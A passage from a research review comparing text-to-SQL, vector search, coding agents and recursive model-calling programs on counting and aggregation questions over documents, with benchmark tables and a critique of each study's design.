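Text-to-SQL passed 60% of attempts, and it passed all three attempts on 50% of questions (its pass^3). If the runs were independent and every question had the same success rate, pass^3 would be only about 22%. Its failures were therefore concentrated on particular questions, so a user could learn to trust it for aggregation but not for questions about people. Vector search had the same outcome in every attempt at a given question, but its accuracy and pass^3 were both 15%.

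### The surname error

All six answers that Amin classed as confident falsehoods came from text-to-SQL, and all six were about people. When the question was about Monica Lozano, for example, the answer included Mondelez and Ternium, where the insiders are two other people called Lozano. A query of this form would produce the error:

```sql
SELECT DISTINCT issuer_name FROM reporting_owner
WHERE owner_name ILIKE '%lozano%';
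```

`ILIKE` ignores capitalization, so the query returns the companies of everyone whose name contains "Lozano". It runs without an error, and the result looks complete.

The model could have avoided this by using the identification number that the SEC gives each insider, which has its own column in the same table. The query could have found Monica Lozano's number and then selected only the rows with that number. However, the prompt in the paper's appendix includes advice to match on a single surname. That advice can't be the whole cause, because GraphRAG's prompt has a similar example and GraphRAG never confused two people. The text-to-SQL prompt also describes an older set of filings, so the prompt used in the test may have been different.

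The error is probably rarer in ordinary use because, apart from one control, Amin deliberately chose people who share a surname with another insider. Four of the five questions about people led to a false statement in at least one run and some other outcome in another, so a test with one run per question could easily have missed the problem.

Adding one sentence to the database description made these falsehoods more common. The databases stored a simplified version of each company name, in lower case and without endings such as "Inc.", so "AEP Texas Inc." became "aep texas". At first, the model's instructions didn't mention this. After Amin added a sentence about it for every system, text-to-SQL started answering questions about people that it had previously refused, and its falsehoods rose to six.

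This is probably because its refusals had come from failed queries rather than caution. The model had instructions to say so when a query returned no rows, so it refused when it searched for a name in the wrong form. Once it knows the right form, more of its queries return rows, and it reports them even if some belong to the wrong person. This explanation is an inference, and it fits poorly with Amin's remark that the missing sentence had handicapped only the graph system. The size of the effect is also uncertain because outcomes varied from run to run.

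GraphRAG's record of no falsehoods depends partly on how falsehoods were defined. Under the scoring rules, wrong companies and wrong citations counted, but wrong numbers did not. Asked where the most subsidiaries are incorporated, GraphRAG answered Delaware, with 2,415. Delaware is correct, but the true number is 62,504, and 2,415 is the figure for a single company. This answer would be a confident falsehood if the term covered any wrong answer stated as fact. Amin recorded eight wrong aggregation answers from GraphRAG as ordinary failures.

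Newer models still write valid queries that select the wrong data. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) tested Claude 5, GPT 6, Llama 4 and Qwen 3.8. Only 1.0% of GPT 6's queries had a syntax error, but 17.7% left out a dimension the question needed, such as region or age group, and 14.2% added one it didn't need. The other three models made more errors of all three kinds. In *GS-QA* (2026), a set of questions about places, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote valid SQL for almost 90% of the questions, but the best score in the test was 44.2%.

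### The head start from a clean table

The main weakness of both experiments is that the database system had better data as well as a better way to compute. In the solar-cell study, it queried the same table that supplied the correct answers, so a perfect set of queries would have scored 100%. Even a perfect search could not guarantee that score, because the index covered 25,662 papers but the researchers had full texts for only 5,491. Most of the papers were indexed only by their abstracts, which may not give a device's efficiency.

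Taking the reference answers from the same table that the SQL system queries also hides mistakes in the table. If the model that extracted the newer records misread an efficiency, the SQL system would repeat the mistake and be marked correct, while a search system that found the correct figure in the paper would be marked wrong.

The lookup questions give some idea of how much access to data matters, because each asks only for the highest efficiency in one named paper and so requires almost no computation. Adding the database still raised accuracy from 40% to 70% for older papers and from 63% to 80% for newer ones. The larger gain for older papers is consistent with better access, because their records came from a separate database that people had compiled, whereas the newer records came from full texts. Only a design that gives both tools the same records can separate the effect of access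 from that of computation.

*Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) tested three systems on 154 questions about tables containing errors. In one condition the researchers marked the errors, and in another they repaired them beforehand. In the supplier example, marking an error would mean telling the agent that someone typed "north" instead of "North", while repairing it would mean correcting the file. Accuracy was 39 to 59 percentage points higher with repaired tables than with marked errors.

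Koshorek and colleagues kept the SQL step and changed how they chose the table's columns. In one version, people designed columns that covered everything the test questions would need. In the other, a model chose the columns after seeing 12 documents and 10 sample questions. In both versions, a model filled in the rows. The table below shows the share of answers that a judging model accepted.

| Documents | SQL, columns chosen by people | SQL, columns chosen by a model | Vector search | As much text as fits in the prompt |
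|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel descriptions | 90% | 52% | 33% | 47% |
| Football World Cup articles | 86% | 77% | 68% | 44% |
| Financial reports (aggregation questions) | 73% | 23% | 60% | 4% |

When a model chose the columns, SQL's lead over vector search on the hotel questions shrank from 57 points to 19. On the financial reports, SQL went from 13 points ahead to 36 points behind. One cause was a column described only as "The capital expenditure of the company", with no unit. The model recorded one million as 1 for one company and one billion as 1 for another, so their values could not be meaningfully compared.

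The hotel result is the most informative of the three. OpenAI's o3, the model behind the vector search system, scored 71% on the World Cup questions without seeing any documents, so memory may account for much of the World Cup scores. The hotel pages were new to the models, but software had written them from structured records, which probably made them easier than most documents to turn back into a table. People designed the better columns in only a few hours. An organisation that asks similar questions every week could easily justify that time, but it would be harder to justify for a single question about an unfamiliar set of files.

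Repeated searching did not make up for the missing table. OpenAI's agent could search the hotel pages any number of times but scored 18%, while a single vector search scored 33%. Koshorek and colleagues suggest that the model could not detect when it had found everything.

### Counting in raw text

Current models still make many errors when they build tables from ordinary documents. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025) scores the cells of such tables with F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing entries. On academic documents, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 58.6% when given the documents directly and 28.5% when given only retrieved passages. Retrieval slightly helped some models on financial documents, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro from 41.6% to 45.9%, but that is still too low to rely on for an exact total. Lin reports a much higher average F1 of 0.87, across three collections, for answers from a system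 that extracts fields in advance and then filters them with SQL-like queries, so the approach can work well on some documents.

Without a table, a model can try to read every document. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CorpusQA* with financial, education and property documents. They computed the correct answers by running SQL on a table extracted from the documents, but gave the tested systems only the original documents. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model.

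| Size of collection | All documents in the prompt | Reading in pieces, with notes | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 80% | 68% | 56% |
| 1 million tokens | 51% | 45% | 17% |
| 4 million tokens | too large | 22% | 2% |
| 10 million tokens | too large | 11% | 1% |

None of these methods used a computation tool, yet reading the smallest collection in full beat RAG by 24 points. Much of a database's advantage over passage search could therefore come from covering every record. RAG's collapse on larger collections is consistent with this explanation. In some of the largest tests, it retrieved fewer passages than there were documents, which made a correct answer impossible. Full reading also has limits, since its accuracy fell by 29 points between the two smaller collections even though the model received all the text.

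Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tried the opposite combination, exact computation with incomplete search, in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Their questions required counts, extremes and rankings over about 2,000 résumés. They gave Qwen2.5-14B, an older small model, tools for counting, sorting and finding the highest or lowest values, plus a filter to remove irrelevant documents. The F1 score, out of 100, rose from 1.5 with standard RAG to 6.6. Most of that gain came from the tools, because a version without the filter scored almost as well.

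Counting, however, scored 0.01 because the search had given the counting tool the wrong résumés, even though the tool could add correctly. Sorting did best, at 14.7, perhaps because a partly correct ranking can earn partial credit, unlike a wrong count. In this test, computation helped a little when the evidence was incomplete, but not with counting.

Zhu and colleagues argue that building a table first is often the wrong approach, because it is expensive and the table's fixed structure may not fit later questions. One test question was how many papers apply to the legal domain. A system that had organised the papers into a graph in advance failed because the graph's structure did not include that concept. Their agent searched the text for words such as "legal" and "law", broadened and narrowed the search as needed, and reached the correct count. The agent saves the passages it filters out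 so that it can recover them if it has removed too many. A model then judges the remaining passages.

Across 362 counting questions, this agent found 21% of the relevant passages with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.8% for basic RAG. Yet its average miscount was larger, at 86% of the true number against 53%. This may be partly because the measure limits the error to 100% for answers that are too low but sets no limit for answers that are too high. A system that finds almost nothing and guesses low can therefore score better than one that finds more and sometimes overcounts. On a smaller collection without the unrelated papers, the agent found 62% of the relevant passages and had the lowest average error of any system, about 2.7 items per question.

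Zhu and colleagues also converted 48 databases into text and asked 201 questions about them. Their agent found 89% of the relevant passages, but its average miscount was 26%. A general-purpose agent that writes code, smolagents, had an average miscount of 36% but the lowest median, at 10%, which suggests that it was usually close and occasionally far off. The correct answers came from running the dataset's own SQL queries on the original databases, so the test doesn't show how often GPT-4o-mini would have written correct queries itself.

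## Experiments giving search and code the same text

In several studies from 2025 and 2026, every system started from the same raw text, so none had the advantage of a clean table. In the broadest study, a coding agent beat search-based systems by a wide margin at labelling and counting, but only slightly at reading comprehension. Part of its lead, however, came from finding text rather than from computing. When every record needs a judgement, programs have worked best when they could call a language model.

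### A coding agent on five benchmarks

In *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (2026), Cao, Yin and colleagues tested GPT-5, a 2025 model, on 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gave the model the ten best-matching documents or 300-word chunks. A search agent could run repeated searches and open whole documents, but could not run code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was given only the text's location and could use shell commands and Python. GPT-5 also read the full text when it was short enough, using overlapping windows for texts longer than 200,000 tokens.

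| Benchmark | Task | RAG | Search agent | Reading everything | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oolong-Synthetic | Label every entry in a long list, then count or compare the labels | 45.5 | 31.4 | 59.2 | 71.8 |
| Oolong-Real | Count or track events in transcripts of a role-playing game | 13.4 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 33.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Follow a chain of facts through 100,000 web pages | 65.0 | 72.5 | too large | 88.5 |
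| Natural Questions | Find a short fact in about three trillion tokens | 47.0 | 49.0 | too large | 56.0 |
| LongBench-v2 | Answer multiple-choice questions about long documents | 50.5 | 59.0 | 61.0 | 61.5 |

Most of these scores are percentages of correct answers, but the Oolong benchmarks give partial credit for numbers. A count off by d earns 0.75 to the power d, so a count off by two earns 0.56. Codex's 71.8 on Oolong-Synthetic is therefore not the share of questions it got exactly right.

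Codex beat the search agent by 40 points on Oolong-Synthetic but by only 2.5 points, or five questions, on LongBench-v2. On the Oolong tasks, it wrote a lot of code and read little of the text directly. LongBench-v2 questions are about what a document means, which leaves little for a program to do. Codex wrote almost no code there and answered only one more question correctly than GPT-5 did by reading everything.

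On Oolong-Synthetic, Codex beat RAG by 26 points, and reading everything beat RAG by 14. On Oolong-Real, the margins were 20 and 9 points. About half of the coding agent's advantage over RAG could therefore come from covering all of the text, which agrees with the results on counting in raw documents. This estimate is rough because GPT-5 read the longer texts in pieces and then had to combine its partial answers.

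### When the coding agent is mostly searching

BrowseComp-Plus involves little arithmetic, yet Codex beat the search agent on it by 16 points. One question was to identify a professional gamer whose game came from a company with a founder married to a parenting expert. Codex used `rg`, a fast alternative to grep, to search for "Riot Games" and "Brandon Beck". It found a page about Beck's wife, checked where she had earned her doctorate, and found a player of one of Riot's games who matched the remaining clues.

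The question named neither Riot Games nor Beck, so the model must have guessed them from memory and used the search to check. That is a good way to use lexical search, which needs the right words, but it depends on the model knowing something about the subject, so it would help less with a company's private files.

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) calls this approach direct corpus interaction, in which the agent searches the raw text with grep, file reads and short scripts instead of receiving a ranked list from a search service. *GrepSeek* (2026) trained a model to search this way and reports the best overall results on its question-answering benchmarks, especially for questions that need several steps. It also reports that the commands miss facts worded in unexpected ways and do not rank matches by relevance.

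### Differences besides the tool

Cao and colleagues compared systems that had access to the same text but received different instructions. For Oolong-Synthetic, the prompt told Codex that the labels were missing, that it should work them out, and that the file began with a description. The search agent's prompt included none of this and told it not to guess or estimate. In at least one file, the description listed the possible labels, so a search agent that never retrieved it may not have known what to count.

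Codex also cost more than the search agent, averaging $0.70 per question compared with $0.24 on BrowseComp-Plus, and $0.19 compared with $0.09 on Oolong-Synthetic. Spending can't fully explain the difference in scores, because reading the full text cost $1.42 per question on Oolong-Synthetic and scored 12.5 points lower than Codex. But Codex also had its own system prompt and a harness that OpenAI had built for long tasks, so the experiment compares whole products rather than tools alone.

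The layout of the files also affected the score. On a 100-question subset of BrowseComp-Plus, Codex scored 89% when each page was a separate file in a folder and 83% when all the pages were in one large file. The difference is small, at six questions, but the researchers changed only how they stored the text. With separate files, Codex ran fewer searches and more often read a chosen range of lines.

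### Adding a retriever to the coding agent

Cao and colleagues added a search tool to the coding agent Codex, testing both BM25 and dense retrieval. The extra tool lowered Codex's score in eight of nine comparisons and left it unchanged in the other.

| Extra search tool | BrowseComp-Plus, 200 questions | Own search commands per question | 100-question subset, separate files | 100-question subset, one file |
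|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 14.9 | 89% | 83% |
| Dense retrieval | 84.0% | 8.3 | 90% | 86% |
| BM25 | 78.5% | 9.8 | 82% | 82% |

Agents with a retriever ran fewer searches of their own. The researchers suggest that these agents used the retriever by default instead of the more flexible exploration that had worked better, but they don't establish the exact mechanism.

The table only partly supports that explanation. Dense retrieval reduced the agent's own searches the most, but BM25 hurt accuracy more. In the 100-question test, dense retrieval improved accuracy by one question with separate files and three with a single file. The results therefore fit a claim about BM25, which never helped, better than a general rule that coding agents do worse with a retriever. The prompts may also matter, since adding a retriever meant adding instructions on how to use it.

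### Counting contradictions with word patterns

One Oolong-Synthetic question shows how a coding agent can count exactly without knowing whether it is counting the right things. The file contained 1,772 pairs of sentences, each with a date and a user number. The agent had to find the user with the most pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, but the file did not mark which pairs were contradictions.

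Codex wrote a program to extract every pair, then a rule to spot contradictions. The rule checked for words such as "no", "not" and "never", for mismatched quantities such as "only one" and "a series of", for different numbers with the same noun, and for opposites such as "can" and "cannot". Codex ran the rule on all the pairs, looked at the results and added more patterns. It also tried to install a language model trained to recognise contradictions, but this failed, so it kept the rule. It answered "User 23934" after about 300 lines of code and no searches.

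The program solved the coverage problem, because it applied the same rule to every pair and counted the matches correctly. But the rule can misjudge whether a pair is a contradiction, because word patterns have the same weakness here as with the customer emails. For example, it would miss that "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is running", because the pair contains no negation or numbers. Rules like this can do better than chance, since people who write contradicting sentences often use negation, but running the rule doesn't show how often it is wrong.

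The agent only had to find the user with the most contradictions, so errors that affected all users equally wouldn't change the answer. But the margin was small. An early version of the rule found 12 contradictions for user 23934 and 8 for user 46054. If it missed five for the second user and none for the first, the second user actually had more. Cao and colleagues present the example to illustrate the agent's strategy and don't say whether the answer was correct.

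The agent could have tested its rule by labeling 50 randomly chosen pairs itself and comparing those labels with the rule's. It could then have used the measured error rate to say how sure it was of the ranking, rather than answering "User 23934" with no indication that this might be wrong.

### Letting the program call a model

Recursive Language Models, the system in which Zhang and colleagues let a program call a model on each piece of a text, offer a better division of labour for such tasks. The system works as follows:

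1. The harness stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session.
2. It gives the model the question, the length of the text, a short excerpt and instructions for reaching the rest.
3. The model writes code to inspect, search or split the text. The harness runs the code and returns a shortened version of anything it prints.
4. The code can call a language model on any piece of the text and save the reply in another variable.
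5. The model keeps writing code until it marks an answer as final. The answer can be the contents of a variable, so it can be longer than anything the model could write out itself.

Step 4 is the most important because a three-line loop can send a thousand batches of records to a model and collect the labels. Many other agents that can delegate work have to write out each request separately.

To find out how much each part contributes, Zhang and colleagues tested one version without model calls. They used 50 Oolong questions about a text of 131,000 tokens. Each entry in the text is a general-knowledge question, such as "What is a tonne?", and the system has to decide whether the answer would be a number, a place, a person or one of three other types. They also wrote 20 all-pairs questions about shorter texts, such as one asking for every pair of users who had both asked about a number or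 a place. GPT-5 wrote the code, and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the calls. In the runs with Qwen3-Coder, an open model from 2025, no model from another family answered the calls.

| System | Oolong, GPT-5 | All pairs, GPT-5 | Oolong, Qwen3-Coder | All pairs, Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code without model calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Code with model calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
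| Code with up to three levels of calls | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On Oolong, GPT-5 scored lower with code alone than with no code. The program couldn't call a model, so it labeled entries with keyword rules. Many of those labels were wrong, and counting them exactly was no better than reading the entries and counting imperfectly. Letting the program call a model raised the score by 20 points.

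The all-pairs questions gave the opposite result, because most of the work in them is mechanical. In one run, the system found 131 users who met the condition in a text of 787 entries, and those users form 8,515 pairs. Only the 787 entries require judgement, and a double loop then lists the pairs. GPT-5 alone scored almost zero, while GPT-5 with code scored 43.9 even without model calls.

Bad labels still reduce accuracy in the all-pairs task, because a pair is correct only if both users are labeled correctly. A system that finds 90% of the qualifying users can list only about 81% of the qualifying pairs. This may be why model calls still added 14 points when the program did the pairing.

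How much code alone helps depends on the model and the harness. GPT-5's eight-point loss on Oolong is about four questions out of 50, and Qwen3-Coder gained 7.5 points from the same change. GPT-5 also scored 52 on the same Oolong questions in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with the text in a file. Adding model calls helped more consistently, improving results for both models on both tasks. Deeper levels of calls helped GPT-5 but mostly hurt Qwen3-Coder, which made more syntax errors and passed the problem down to each new level.

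Zhang and colleagues also describe runs in which the agent made poor use of a working program. On one all-pairs question, Qwen3-Coder labelled the entries, built the list of pairs and stored an answer in a variable. It then repeated the work five times and finally wrote out a different, wrong answer from memory. On an Oolong question about 3,182 entries, its final program processed at most 1,000 of them, despite instructions not to estimate. The question was only which of two labels was more common, and the sample gave the right answer. If the question had asked for an exact count, the same program would have returned a wrong number without any error message.

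### Tests with other models

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated part of this experiment with two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On Oolong, the recursive system raised DeepSeek's score from 0 to 42.1 but lowered Kimi's from 86.6 to 60.0. Without the system, both models found a single phrase in a long text every time. With it, they succeeded 85% and 90% of the time, and DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 to 89 seconds.

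Neither Oolong result is strong evidence about how well the models count. Wang found that DeepSeek scored zero because it explained its correct answers at length, while the marking program accepted only a fixed format. In the recursive system, Kimi sometimes lost marks for returning a line of Python that would print the answer instead of the answer itself. Wang also ran each condition only once, on 20 questions, with texts of at most 65,536 tokens, half the length that Zhang and colleagues used. The shorter length matters because splitting up a text helps less when a model can already read all of it well.

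Zhang and colleagues also tested a later model, GPT-5.2, on problems that are hard because they take many reasoning steps, not because the text is long. The recursive system raised the overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%. Scores rose from 36.6% to 93.0% in chess, but fell from 26.0% to 5.6% in mathematics and from 40.4% to 11.0% in computer science. When the prompt also explained how to split the problems, the system beat GPT-5.2 alone in every subject. The gain therefore depended heavily on how well the model divided the work.

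In *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) used Oolong-Synthetic to test a system whose main agent writes a script that starts many smaller agents at once, each with its own tools and a share of the entries. With GPT-5, the system scored 81.4, compared with the 71.8 that Cao and colleagues measured for Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, another 2025 model, it scored 89.8. Lumer and colleagues attribute the improvement over Codex to judging each entry instead of matching word patterns.

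That fits the pattern in the recursive experiments, but the comparison is less controlled than it looks. Lumer and colleagues took the Codex score from the earlier paper instead of running Codex themselves. Their texts averaged 629,000 tokens, compared with 536,000 in the earlier paper, so the questions may have differed. The smaller agents could also search the web, and the paper doesn't report their costs, although there may have been thousands of them. The reported margin of error, from 4 to 15 points, accounts for chance in the new score but not in the old one.

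Judging entries separately also did not stop accuracy from falling on longer texts. With GPT-5, the system scored 93 or more on texts of up to 16,000 tokens, but between 53 and 80 on those of 131,000 tokens or more. Each length had only about 15 questions, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the decline is what we would expect from the compounding argument. The system also scored lower on questions with numerical answers (69.3) than on comparisons (89.3). Several mislabelled entries will usually make a count wrong, but may not change a comparison such as "more common than".

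### Grep, vector search and the harness

Sen and colleagues compared grep with vector search, without giving the agents a separate computation tool. With both methods, the agents searched the same long chat histories to answer 116 questions, some of which required combining facts from several conversations. The models ran either in Chronos, a harness the researchers had built, or in one of three commercial coding agents. The search results went straight into the model's context in half of the conditions, and into a file that the agent had to open or search in the other half.

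The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the three largest models.

| Model | Harness | Grep, results in context | Grep, results in file | Vector, results in context | Vector, results in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Chronos | 93.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Chronos | 89.7 | 87.1 | 81.9 | 75.0 |
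| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 93.1 | 55.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chronos | 91.4 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 81.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 |

When the results went into the context, grep beat vector search in all ten combinations of model and harness, by between 2 and 23 points. When the results went into files, each method did better in five. The largest change was for Codex with GPT-5.4 and grep, where accuracy fell from 93.1% (108 correct answers) to 55.2% (64). The model, the histories and the search method were the same, and the only difference was that the agent had to take an extra step to see the results.

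Sen and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes failed to open the file, combine its contents and search again, though they did not trace individual failures. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, moving the whole text from the prompt to a file raised the Oolong score of OpenCode with GPT-5 from 32 to 52 but lowered that of Qwen3-Coder from 36 to 24. A file may help when the text would take up too much of the context and the model handles files well, but it may only get in the way when the results are short.

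A second experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the ranking of the two search methods. One of its conditions appears to be the same as in the first experiment, with the full histories and the results in the context, but the scores are very different. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and grep scored 76.7% in the first experiment and 94.0% in the second. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, it scored 55.2% and 81.9%. Grep won only four of the nine comparisons in the second experiment, and Opus 4.6 now did better with grep in Claude Code than in Chronos. Sen and colleagues do not explain the differences.

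Two measurements of the same condition differ by up to 27 points, which is more than any advantage grep had over vector search in the first experiment. Either some setting changed or the results vary a great deal from run to run. Codex's 38-point fall is even larger, but it was measured only once. The experiments give good reason to report the harness and how it delivers results, but only weak reason to prefer grep.

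The label "grep" was not quite accurate in Chronos either. That harness puts the 15 best vector matches into the context before the agent starts, apparently even when the agent can use only grep. It also adapts its instructions to the type of question. These features are not part of grep, and both could help an agent choose good search words.

### Writing the search itself as a program

A program can also run a series of searches, using the answer to one in the next. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built such a system, PyRAG, in *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code*. One model splits a question into simple parts, and a second writes a Python program using two functions, one that searches and one that has a model answer from the results. If the program crashes, the second model gets the error message and tries to fix the code. If an answer is "unknown", the system repeats that search and retrieves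 ten passages instead of five.

To find how old the actress Virginia Bruce was when she starred in *Let Freedom Ring*, the program searched for the year of the film (1939) and the year of her birth (1910). Python, rather than the model, then subtracted one from the other and returned 29.

All the systems in the main test searched the same copy of Wikipedia. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, PyRAG gave exactly the right answer to 30.8% of questions on average across five benchmarks. Basic RAG averaged 19.0%, and the best system that alternated between searching and writing in ordinary language averaged 26.2%. The alternating system is the fairest comparison because basic RAG gets only one search. Writing the steps as a program gained 4.6 points over the alternating system.

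Part of that gain may come from using a code-specialised version of Qwen to write the programs. Using it instead of the general version added 6.9 points on the 2WikiMultihopQA benchmark. Without those points, PyRAG's score there would fall from 33.4% to 26.5%, below the alternating system's 28.9%. The gap also narrowed after reinforcement learning, with PyRAG averaging 39.2% on four benchmarks and a search agent trained to reason in ordinary language averaging 38.9%.

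The failures are informative because the program records every intermediate value:

- **A missing answer became a search term.** The system needed the population of the city that contains a place called Kirton End. It could not identify the city and stored the answer "unknown". The next line searched for the population of "unknown" and came back with 12,790. The expected answer was 35,124.
- **The program handed simple logic back to the model.** Asked whether two American colleges were both private, the system correctly found "yes" for each. It then asked a model to combine the two answers, and the model said no. One line of Python would have got it right.
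- **The program looped over the wrong thing.** A model returned a list of a sports agent's clients as a single piece of text. The program went through it letter by letter and made more than 400 searches and model calls, for "L", "e", "B" and so on. Python allows this, so there was no error to trigger a repair.

Shi and colleagues examined 100 wrong answers and traced only about 5% to the program. They explain the rest inconsistently: according to the text, missing search results caused roughly half, but according to a figure caption, the model that answers from the results caused about 95%. Either way, writing the search as code did not fix the main weaknesses, which were in finding and reading the evidence.

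The same weaknesses can be present even when the final answer is correct. PyRAG was asked whether *Freakonomics* and *In the Realm of the Hackers* are both American documentaries. It correctly answered no, because the second film is not American, but it had also wrongly recorded that *Freakonomics* is not a documentary. The program combined the four judgements correctly, and the error did not change the answer. If the question had been only about *Freakonomics*, the same stored value would have produced a wrong answer.

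## Experiments isolating what running the code adds

When an agent with a computation tool beats a model that reasons in words, the gain could come from writing the method as a program, from running that program, or from both. Writing a program might help by itself because it forces the model to set out each step exactly. In the experiments that separate the two effects, nearly all of the gain came from running the code.

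### Early work on reasoning with code

In 2022, a common way to improve a model's reasoning was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its steps in words before answering. Two papers from November of that year had the model write the steps as a program instead and used Python to compute the answer. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) reported an average gain of around 12% over chain of thought on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) used Codex, an early OpenAI model (not the later coding agent of the same name), and raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 65.6% with chain of thought to 72.0% with programs. When one number in each problem was replaced with a number of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 23.1% with chain of thought but only to 61.2% with programs.

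Gao and colleagues also had Codex write the program and then work out the answer itself instead of running the program. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, so the interpreter clearly mattered. But the examples in the prompt apparently went straight from the program to the answer, leaving the model no room to work through the code. This may be why it did so much worse than with ordinary chain of thought.

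*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) combines execution by Python with execution by the model. Python runs every line it can, and the model supplies the results of the rest, such as a call to an undefined function `is_sarcastic`. The system scored 84% on a set of 23 difficult tasks, 12 points more than chain of thought, and it needed both kinds of execution to do so. The programs in Recursive Language Models that call a model on each piece of text divide the work in much the same way.

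*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared three formats for calling tools. On 82 tasks that usually needed several tools, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 succeeded 74.4% of the time when it wrote its calls in Python (a method called CodeAct), 53.7% in a fixed text format and 52.4% in JSON, a standard data format. The tools ran in all three conditions, so the experiment doesn't compare writing code with running it. Python's main advantage was that one action could loop over many inputs. When each task needed only one call, Python was the best format for just 8 of the 17 models.

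### The same program, simulated and run

Tong and colleagues separated writing from running by comparing three routes to an answer:

1. The model reasons in words and may not use code.
2. The model writes a Python program, works out in words what it would return, and answers.
3. Python runs the program from the second route.

A similar, invented problem shows how the routes can differ. The task is to make 15 with as few coins as possible, using coins worth 1, 5 and 8. The answer is three coins, because 5 + 5 + 5 = 15.

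Reasoning in words, a model might take the largest coin first. It would use an 8, a 5 and two 1s, and answer "four". On the second route, it might write this correct program, which finds the best answer for every total from 1 to 15:

```python
coins = [1, 5, 8]
best = [0]
for total in range(1, 16):
    best.append(1 + min(best[total - c] for c in coins if c <= total))
print(best[15])
```

The model then has to fill in the 15 values itself. If it overlooks 5 + 5 and writes 3 instead of 2 for a total of 10, the mistake carries forward and the final answer is again "four". Python runs the same program and prints 3.

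Simulating a flawed program can also give a better answer than running it. If the program had taken the largest coin first, Python would have returned 4, while a model reading the program might have noticed the three 5s and answered correctly.

The main test had 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, string and graph problems, and optimisation problems such as finding the shortest tour of a set of places. Six models each attempted 1,113 problems with three random seeds, for a total of 20,034 attempts on each route. The models, all small or older, were Codestral, Mixtral-8x22B, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Gemini Flash 2.5.

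| Route | Accuracy | Change from the route above | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 17.2% | | |
| Writing code and simulating it | 17.4% | +0.15 points | −0.30 to +0.61 |
| Running the same code in Python | 48.8% | +31.47 points | +29.20 to +33.71 |

Writing code without running it made almost no difference, and the interval makes an average benefit above 0.6 points unlikely. Running the code raised every model's score by 24 to 37 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored highest when answering in words, gained the least.

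In 33.1% of attempts, Python returned the right answer and the model's simulation was wrong. The reverse happened in 1.6%. The condition in the two-stage risk model described earlier compares these two rates. They imply that the model got the wrong answer for about two-thirds of the correct programs and the right answer for about 3% of those that failed. The 3% may overstate how often models correct for bad code when simulating it, because a model can ignore its program and solve the problem directly.

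The claim that code loses nothing compared with words has weaker support. Tong and colleagues translated programs back into words, gave them to models as reasoning, and found no significant difference from the models' own reasoning in words. But in a test with Claude Haiku 4.5, the translated reasoning did worse at every setting, by 6 to 13 points. Some of that loss could come from the translation, since the gap shrank as the translating model was given more examples.

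These results are relevant to the compounding argument but not to coverage, because the experiments compared running code with unaided reasoning, not with search, on fully specified problems. They also allowed only one attempt per program, so an agent that can repair its code might gain more.

### Results by difficulty and type of task

As Tong and colleagues made problems harder, for example by using longer numbers or larger tables, accuracy fell much less with Python than with the other two routes. This fits an earlier finding in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models* (La Malfa, 2024) that a routine's computational complexity affects how well a model can simulate it.

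The pattern is less clear when the tasks are grouped by how the work grows with input size. The last three columns show the percentage of correct answers.

| Growth of the work | Problems | Words | Simulated code | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (arithmetic) | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Logarithmic (binary search) | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
| Linear (selection, string matching) | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
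| Quadratic (e.g. dynamic programming) | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| Other polynomial (e.g. scheduling, some sorting) | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NP-hard (e.g. shortest tours) | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |

More than half of the total gain came from NP-hard problems, for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. On linear tasks, such as counting suppliers, Python added only 2.5 points.

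That is poor evidence against using code to count, because something else seems to have gone wrong. Python scored only 7.5% on the linear tasks, even though short, well-known programs can solve them. All six models also scored zero by every route on ten tasks, including scheduling, which suggests a problem with the task descriptions, the answer format or the marking. Leaving out those ten tasks would raise accuracy to about 19% on the first two routes and 54% with Python, so they don't explain the gap between them.

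### Code execution compared with reasoning training

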